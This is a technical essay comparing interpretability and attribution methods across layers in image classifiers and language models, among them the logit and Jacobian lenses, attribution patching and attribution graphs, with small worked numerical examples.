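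The hand-made patches were tested on only one network, many pairs of classes don't suggest a patch like this, and some icons have little or no effect when turned into patches. Adversarial patches, which a program optimises to fool a network, work far more reliably. The hand-made patches are interesting because people designed them from their understanding of the network, and because the atlas led them to look for such patches.

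Finding out what a late feature detects requires looking at the pictures that activate it, including pictures from classes other than the one it is labeled with.

### Concept attributions by layer

Visual-TCAV starts from user-defined concepts, so no one has to guess a feature's meaning from its class label. De Santis and colleagues applied it to the last seven layers of ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and VGG16. The networks did not recognise the concept "car" well in the earlier of these layers, and concept attributions rose substantially towards the output. Maps of where a concept appeared were finer in the earlier layers.

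The method adds up the attributions over the whole picture, so having fewer positions can't explain the rise. But the rise could partly come from the way the method discards negative values and rescales the positive ones.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| All positive contributions | 30 | 12 |
| All negative contributions | −20 | −2 |
| Net contribution | 10 | 10 |
| Concept's share after rescaling | 6/30 = 0.2 | 6/12 = 0.5 |

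The concept's score more than doubles although its contribution stays the same. Positive and negative contributions seem to be more evenly balanced in early layers, as Melander and colleagues found in ResNet-50, so this effect may be real. A low score can also mean that a layer doesn't yet represent the whole concept clearly, even if it contains the components that later layers use to build it.

The final layer usually had the highest score, but for "golf ball", the concepts "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes had more influence in earlier layers. This depended on both the concept and the network. A user who examined only the last layer could underestimate such concepts.

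Class-specific concepts appeared earlier in a network that De Santis and colleagues trained to classify the gender of celebrities in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. "Lipstick" and "beard" already favoured one class in the earlier layers they examined. De Santis and colleagues suggest this may be because the task is simpler than classifying ImageNet images, which is plausible, since two classes require fewer shared features than 1,000.

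The way the method computes scores may also be a reason. For a two-class network with a single output, it gives the second class the opposite score of the first. It then assigns zero attribution to any class whose score has fallen from the baseline. So if the gender classifier has a single output, each picture can give a concept a positive attribution to only one of the two classes, in every layer. Training the same network on tasks with 2, 10 and 100 classes, with one output per class, would allow a fairer comparison of the layer in which concepts begin to favour one class.

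### Vision transformers

De Santis and colleagues leave vision transformers to future work. These networks use attention to exchange information between patches of a picture, so by a late layer the activations at one patch can contain evidence from elsewhere in the picture. This makes it harder to say where a concept is. However, standard vision transformers keep the same number of patches in every layer, so a small average in an early layer can't come from that layer having more positions.

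Features in vision transformers change with depth much as they do in convolutional networks. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from every layer of three models: a transformer trained on labelled pictures, CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). They described about 6,600 features by hand. Early features responded to colours, lines and other simple patterns, while later ones responded to objects and their parts. For example, a corner detector in the first layer fired only when the corner fitted inside a single patch, while a later feature responded to the foreheads of many animals.

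People in Kim and colleagues' study rated features in the middle layers hardest to interpret. Some of these features responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, which are harder to recognise than a colour or a dog. The atlas suggests a steadier progression towards recognisable things in convolutional networks, but the two studies used different kinds of features, and the atlas did not include interpretability ratings from people.

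To connect features to classes, they estimated how much each feature affected the class's logit through features in the next layer. They multiplied gradients by the difference between the feature's activation and its median activation, then kept the features with the largest effects at each layer. They also tried a correction that removes or rescales some of the paths gradients take backwards, because gradients in vision transformers are known to be noisy.

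This table shows the percentage of the class's score that the chosen features could restore on their own, averaged over different numbers of features. The score is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. The test used 1,500 ImageNet pictures.

| How the features were chosen | Labelled pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
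| Corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The correction helped all three models, so much of the error with ordinary gradients came from how the attributions were calculated rather than from the features. But each result covers a whole chain of features from the first layer to the last. If the late features alone restored most of the class's score, the result could be good even when attributions in the early layers were poor. Repeating the test with features from one layer at a time would show whether attributions in vision transformers also become less reliable further from the output.

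## Does depth matter in the same way in language models?

A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a sequence of tokens, it computes a logit for every token that could come next. GPT-2, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, has about 50,000 tokens, roughly fifty times as many classes as an ImageNet network. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network called the MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales this vector to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix to get the logits.

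The final residual stream therefore has the same role as the penultimate layer. Links between features and tokens become harder to interpret in earlier layers, much as they do in image classifiers. But the rescaling can distort an attribution even just before the output. The last layers also mostly serve to predict the next token, so the more abstract links tend to be in the middle layers.

### The logit lens

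The simplest way to link a hidden activation to tokens is to pretend that the remaining layers do nothing. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's last step directly to the residual stream h of a hidden layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(h)),

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens for any layer and position.

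The logit lens is a reasonable approximation in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream and few additions remain. It fails in early layers because a model doesn't have to keep a concept in the same direction from layer to layer. Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, and after the last layer the first stands for "orange" and the second for "lemon". If an early layer stores orange as (0, 1) and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the logit lens would read the early activation as "lemon".

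One remedy is the tuned lens, which trains a linear map for each layer so that the layer's readout matches the model's final prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that when a model works out an intermediate result on the way to an answer, the tuned lens often shows the answer instead. This happens because its training rewards any correlation with the output.

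### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, uses the network's gradients. A Jacobian is a table of gradients with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at layer l and position t, and the outputs are the numbers in the final stream at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The lens averages these tables:

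J(l) = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t).

The average covers a thousand prompts resembling the model's training text. It produces one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h)).

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. In the orange example, the later layers' gradients show that increasing the second number increases the first number of the final stream, so the Jacobian lens correctly gives "orange".

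*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) explains that the lens ranks tokens only by the dot product of h with a fixed direction for each token, because the rescaling divides all scores by the same number and the softmax keeps their order. Each direction comes from the averaged gradients and the token's unembedding weights. The lens is therefore related to activation times gradient, but it averages the gradient over many texts before multiplying it by the activation.

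Gradients are averaged across prompts because the gradient from one prompt mixes what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say with how the model is using it in that prompt. A made-up example, in which an activation for France is measured in ten prompts, shows the difference.

| Prompts | Effect on "France" | Effect on "Paris" | Effect on "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 asks for the capital | 1 | 3 | 0 |
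| 1 asks for the language | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 ask for neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The averaged readout is "France", which describes the activation well. But in the first prompt, the activation's largest effect is on "Paris". To explain why the model answered "Paris" there, a user would need the gradient for that prompt.

### What the lens finds at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 per cent of the way through the network. They found that the layers fell into three bands.

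| Layers | Typical readout | Match with the model's next token | Persistence across nearby positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | mostly noise | near zero | about as low as chance |
| about 38 to 92 | abstract concepts and intermediate results | low, rising slowly | high |
| about 92 to 100 | the token about to appear | jumps steeply | falls back towards chance |

In one test, the model had to calculate 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a position in the middle of the word "crookedly", the readouts changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" as depth increased. In the last layers they switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

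This order differs from the one in InceptionV1, where the layer closest to whole classes, mixed5b, also has the most reliable links. In Claude, the last few layers also correspond most closely to the classes, but the class is only the next piece of text. The model's intermediate result, "seven", appears some layers earlier, where the lens is less exact.

Readouts from the middle layers do have predictive value. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal component along the "Rugby" direction at every position in the text, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials.

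They also recorded the model's whole activation vector for a concept and split it into the part that a few lens directions can rebuild and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength. This is good evidence that the lens picks out what the model can report. But token labels leave out much of the activation, since the lens directions together accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in any layer beyond what random directions did.

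### Noise in the model or in the lens?

The noise in the first third of the layers resembles the arbitrary labels that Carter and colleagues saw in the early layers of their atlas. It is just as hard to interpret, because the early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to show such content. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

They looked for evidence of a change at layer 38 that didn't depend on the lens. In sentences such as one about a sister who wants to visit a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors, using 16 pairs of names and 40 sentences. They then measured where each layer's activation lay between the two countries. In early layers, it shifted smoothly as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between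 them.

Something in the model's processing therefore changes around layer 38, but the experiment doesn't show that earlier layers are empty. When the input clearly named a single country, that country began to appear in the lens after only a few layers.

Results from other models also suggest caution in interpreting a failed readout. Gong and colleagues used the Jacobian lens as the first stage of a method for finding concepts of several tokens, because the lens alone can show only "black" for the concept "black hole". They tested the method on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, in a preset band of middle layers. Each of 2,400 prompts required an intermediate concept that the text only hinted at. The method ranked that concept in its top ten in 36.6 per cent of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with another lens, the R-lens, on the same prompts and models. In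 many cases, then, one lens found a concept that the other missed. Because a success at any layer in the band counted, these figures don't show how the readouts change with depth.

### Two ways to average

The Jacobian lens and an activation atlas both average linear effects over contexts, but in a different order. An atlas multiplies each activation by the gradient from its own picture, then averages the results within each group of similar activations. The lens first averages the gradients of a whole layer into a single matrix, then applies that matrix to any activation the user wants to read.

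The order can change the label. For example, we can add 90 pictures without windows to the ten window pictures described earlier, of which two have water and five have a road. The water feature has an activation of 2 in 20 of the added pictures, and the other 70 have neither water nor road. The fireboat score is again 2 · ReLU(windows + water − 1.5), and the streetcar score uses the same formula with road in place of water.

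| | "Fireboat" | "Streetcar" |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with windows where the gradient is 2 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average attribution of windows in those ten (atlas) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Pictures of any kind where the gradient is 2 | 22 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Average gradient for windows (lens) | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The atlas labels the windows "streetcar", but a lens would label them "fireboat" because it also counts the 20 pictures of open water, where windows would have raised the fireboat score if there had been any. The atlas describes what windows do where they occur, whereas the lens estimates their effect in a typical context, including contexts where they never appear.

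Because the lens uses one matrix per layer, it also applies the same average to all text, even if a feature supports a token in one kind of text and counts against it in another. An atlas could separate the two cases if their activation vectors differ enough to land in different cells. However, the lens needs no grid, clustering or minimum number of activations per cell, and it works on a single activation at a single position.

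### What survives the averaging

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that go into it. If a feature adds 2 to one token in half of all texts and 2 to another token in the rest, the average adds 1 to each, which happens in no text. In four open language models, they compared the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of the mean Jacobian. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix amplifies one direction. The mean's singular values differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

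Their theory explains which directions the average keeps. Let v be a direction in the residual stream with length 1, and let K be the Jacobian for one context and one lag, the lag being the number of positions between the activation and its effect. K × v is the change in the final stream when the activation moves in direction v. They define three quantities:

- magnitude a = the average length of K × v over all contexts and lags;
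- lag coherence = the average over contexts of the length of (K × v averaged over lags), divided by a;
- context coherence = the length of K × v averaged over both lags and contexts, divided by the numerator of the lag coherence.

When the three are multiplied, each denominator cancels against the numerator before it, and only the last numerator is left:

a × lag coherence × context coherence = length of (J × v).

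Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because the average of several vectors cannot be longer than their average length. Multiplying the two coherences gives the length of the average response divided by the average length of the responses. This is the same coherence ratio as before, calculated for Jacobians instead of attributions.

Four made-up directions of equal magnitude show how the product works. To keep the arithmetic simple, each response is a single number, measured at two lags in two contexts.

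| Direction | Context 1 | Context 2 | Magnitude | Lag coherence | Context coherence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 4, −2 | 4, −2 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| D | 4, −2 | −2, 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

All four directions have the same typical effect, but the lens responds three times as strongly to A as to the others. It responds less to B because B's effect changes sign from one position to the next, as a grammar feature's might, and less to C because C's effect depends on the text. D shows that the division between the two coherences is partly a convention. If we average over contexts first, D's lag coherence becomes 1 and its context coherence becomes 1/3, but their product stays the same.

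This derivation uses only algebra, so it holds for any network. The terms cancel for any set of lags, whether the lags start at 1, as in Ostrow and colleagues, or include the same position, as in Gurnee and colleagues.

A more detailed version of the theory does need assumptions, and a real model may not satisfy any of them. It treats each Jacobian as the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to one context. The shared part consists of fixed directions, each of which grows or shrinks at a constant rate across layers and positions, independently of the others. The context-specific part must be no larger than the shared part, and its effects in different contexts must mostly point in different directions. If the shared directions also differ enough in strength, the strongest directions of the average Jacobian stay close to them.

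The product also describes directions in the stream, not tokens. A token's lens direction is a mixture of the directions that remain after averaging, each weighted by its strength and by how well its effect matches the token's unembedding weights. Two tokens can therefore share most of their readout. The product does not depend on how often or how strongly a feature is active, so a direction that is strong in the lens can explain any share of the activations' variance. This is consistent with the low figures that Gurnee and colleagues reported.

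### Tests in toy models

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues generated sequences from a process with three hidden states, each moving around a small ring. The sequences revealed the states only some of the time, so predicting the next token required remembering them. They trained two-layer transformers on the task and compared them with a mathematically ideal predictor.

They varied one factor at a time. To change the magnitude, they made the states persist with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 per step, since a longer-lasting state affects predictions for longer. The lens ranked the three states in the expected order in every training run. To change the lag coherence, they moved the states around a ring of eight places at speeds of 0, 2 and 4 places per step. A speed of 4 is half a turn, so the effect reverses at every position. The order again matched the prediction, except in the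 second layer of one run.

To test context coherence, they added a key that sometimes inverted what the next token revealed about a state. The lens still ranked the states correctly, but the measured values fitted less well. The state whose meaning the key inverted half the time should have had a context coherence of 0, but the value was much higher in the transformers. Predictions of the persistence at which two states would swap ranks were exact for the ideal predictor and off by up to 0.07 for the transformers.

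These tests support the account of what the lens tends to pick out. They can't explain the three bands in Claude, because a two-layer network has no early third. Measuring the three factors layer by layer in a large model would help explain the early noise. High magnitude with low coherence would mean early directions have strong effects that cancel in the average, while low magnitude would mean they have little effect.

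### Attributions for a single prompt

To study a single prompt, researchers usually compare it with a second one that differs in one detail. In a standard example, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag and the right answer is "John". In activation patching, researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace one activation with its value from the clean prompt, and measure how much the logit of "Mary" rises relative to that of "John". Activation patching is a form of ablation whose reference value comes from a real text.

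Each replacement needs its own forward pass. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed to estimate the result with a gradient instead:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient at the corrupted activation.

Two forward passes and one backward pass then cover every activation in the model. Nanda calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster when covering every attention head at every position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL. The formula multiplies activation by gradient, with the other prompt as the baseline, so saturation and interactions affect it as they do in image classifiers.

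The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the direction of the replacement. Suppose windows and water are both 1 in the clean input and 0 in the corrupted one, and the fireboat score is 2 · ReLU(windows + water − 1.5). Adding only the clean windows value to the corrupted input doesn't change the score, and the gradient there is 0, so the estimate is right. Removing windows from the clean input lowers the score by 1, but the estimate is a drop of 2, as in the earlier comparison of methods.

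### Where the estimate matches real interventions

Nanda compared estimates with real patches in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names, using scatter plots but reporting no correlations. The estimates matched well for the outputs of single attention heads, for the heads' inner parts, and for the output of every layer except the first MLP. They matched poorly for that MLP and for the whole residual stream.

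The failure at the first MLP fits the pattern from image classifiers. In GPT-2 Small, this MLP seems to act largely as an extension of the input vectors, and there is no reason to expect the model to behave linearly between the vectors of two different words. Nanda guesses that the estimates work best near the end of a chain of processing and worst in early layers, where many steps remain, but calls this speculative.

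For the residual stream, however, Nanda found that rescaling ruined the estimates close to the final layer. He had expected them to be nearly perfect there, since only the unembedding remains. For example, suppose the stream is two numbers, (3, 0) for "John" in the corrupted prompt and (0, 3) for "Mary" in the clean one. The model divides the stream by its length of 3 and subtracts the first number from the second, so the score is −1 for the corrupted prompt and 1 for the clean one. The real effect of the patch is therefore 2.

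The gradient accounts for only half of it. Shrinking the 3 in (3, 0) by a small amount changes only the vector's length, and dividing by the length cancels that change, so the gradient for the first number is 0. The gradient for the second number is 1/3. The estimate is therefore −3 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 = 1.

In a language model, an attribution can be inexact even one step from the output, depending partly on the size of the patch. Patching a single head usually causes little error, because the head adds only a small part of the stream and hardly changes its overall length. The error can be larger in the first layers, where the stream is still small and one component can make up a large part of it.

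When a gradient estimate disagrees with the real intervention, the intervention can be the misleading one. In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads take over when an earlier head stops working, so removing the earlier head may have little effect even though the model was using it. Nanda notes that a gradient can still identify such a head as important.

### What a benchmark adds

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a larger scale. Each method ranks the connections between parts of a model, and the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, from 0.1 per cent up to all of them. It replaces the rest with their values from a different prompt and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. The error is the average gap in behaviour between the reduced model and the full one, so 0 is best.

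The table includes two versions of integrated gradients, one whose path starts from the model's input and one with a separate path in each layer. Both use five steps.

| Model and task | Real patching | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, from the input | Integrated gradients, in each layer | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
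| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1, easier science questions | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1, harder science questions | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Averaging the gradient along a path helps a good deal for the names in Qwen-2.5, but plain attribution patching does as well or better for the science questions. Surprisingly, real patching does far worse on Qwen-2.5 than its own approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they could run it on fewer examples, and because the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. They also trained a small model with a known set of relevant connections. In that model, real patching scored 0.28 at ranking the true connections, where 1 is perfect, while attribution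 patching scored 0.73 and a random order scored 0.44.

A close match with single interventions is therefore not enough to find the right set of features. The benchmark's scores also can't show whether depth matters, because each score covers connections from all layers together.

### Changing the backward pass

Nanda also mentions a simple remedy for the rescaling problem, which is to treat the length of the stream as a constant when calculating the gradient. In the example, the gradients become −1/3 and 1/3, and the estimate is −3 × (−1/3) + 3 × 1/3 = 2, which matches the real effect. The estimate is exact here only because both streams have the same length. If the clean stream were (0, 6), the estimate would be 3 and the real effect would still be 2.

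*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the model's other non-linear steps, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method also holds constant the attention weights and the factor by which an activation function scales its input. Where the model multiplies two signals, the method passes back only half of the gradient to each, because otherwise both would get full credit for the same product. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a different backward pass. Positive-only rules lose track of the class, but this method can avoid that because the simplest rule for linear steps keeps negative contributions.

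Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts from the task with the names, in eight models from four families. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 with the new rules. The improvement was largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, the two places where Nanda had seen failures.

A single correlation over a whole model can make the first method look worse than it is. Suppose the real effects in four layers are 4, 1, 2 and 3, and the estimates are 0.67, 1, 2 and 3. Three of the four estimates are exact, yet the correlation is almost 0. In GPT-2 Large, bad estimates for a few MLPs, most obviously the first, could account for much of the low correlation. Separate correlations for each layer would show whether they do.

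The test also covers only one narrow kind of sentence. On another task, subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, the new method selected features about as faithfully as integrated gradients, with less computation. Still, much of the error seems to come from the backward calculation, as Kim and colleagues found in vision transformers.

### When neighbouring layers agree

Another way to compare depths is to check whether attributions in adjacent layers involve the same features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* with attribution graphs, which map the features that contributed to a result and the links between them. Their features come from transcoders, networks that approximate a model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time.

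Most attribution graphs explain the logit of a token. Palit and colleagues instead explain the score of a probe, a linear classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in a layer's residual stream. They built one graph for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured the overlap between graphs for neighbouring layers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in either. If two graphs share 90 features and each has 5 of its own, the index is 0.9.

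The overlap was low in early layers, reached about 0.9 between layers 8 and 12, and stayed there through the final layer. The plotted results come from one representative prompt for each of four concepts, so it is unclear how much the curve varies from text to text.

Part of the rise may occur because the graph for a late layer can include features from all the layers before it. If every layer adds ten features and none drop out, the graphs for layers 1 and 2 share 10 of 20 features, an overlap of 0.5, while those for layers 9 and 10 share 90 of 100, an overlap of 0.9.

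Overlap measures a kind of stability and doesn't establish that the graphs are faithful to the model. The index ignores the size and sign of the attributions, so two graphs with the same features overlap completely even if one has all the signs reversed. If the transcoders miss a feature that the model relies on, that feature will be missing from every graph, and the graphs will agree more as a result. The low overlap in early layers is also ambiguous, because it could come from unreliable attributions or from accurate ones in a part of the network where the processing changes quickly.

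Palit and colleagues' ablations are better evidence. At layer 22, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the next token's graph changed that token every time and left the score almost the same. The effects were less separate for truthfulness at layer 14, where the score fell only from 41.9 to 29.8 and the token changed in a quarter of cases.

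Two features from the first transcoder layer accounted for most of the toxicity signal. One fires on insults about people's mental capacity and the other on strong expletives and slurs. An image classifier has nothing comparable at that depth, because its first layers detect only edges and colours, whereas a language model receives whole words from the start. An early feature in a language model can therefore have a specific and stable meaning, even where the Jacobian lens returns noise. Its attribution may still be inaccurate, and the ablations can't test this because they remove features from many layers at once.
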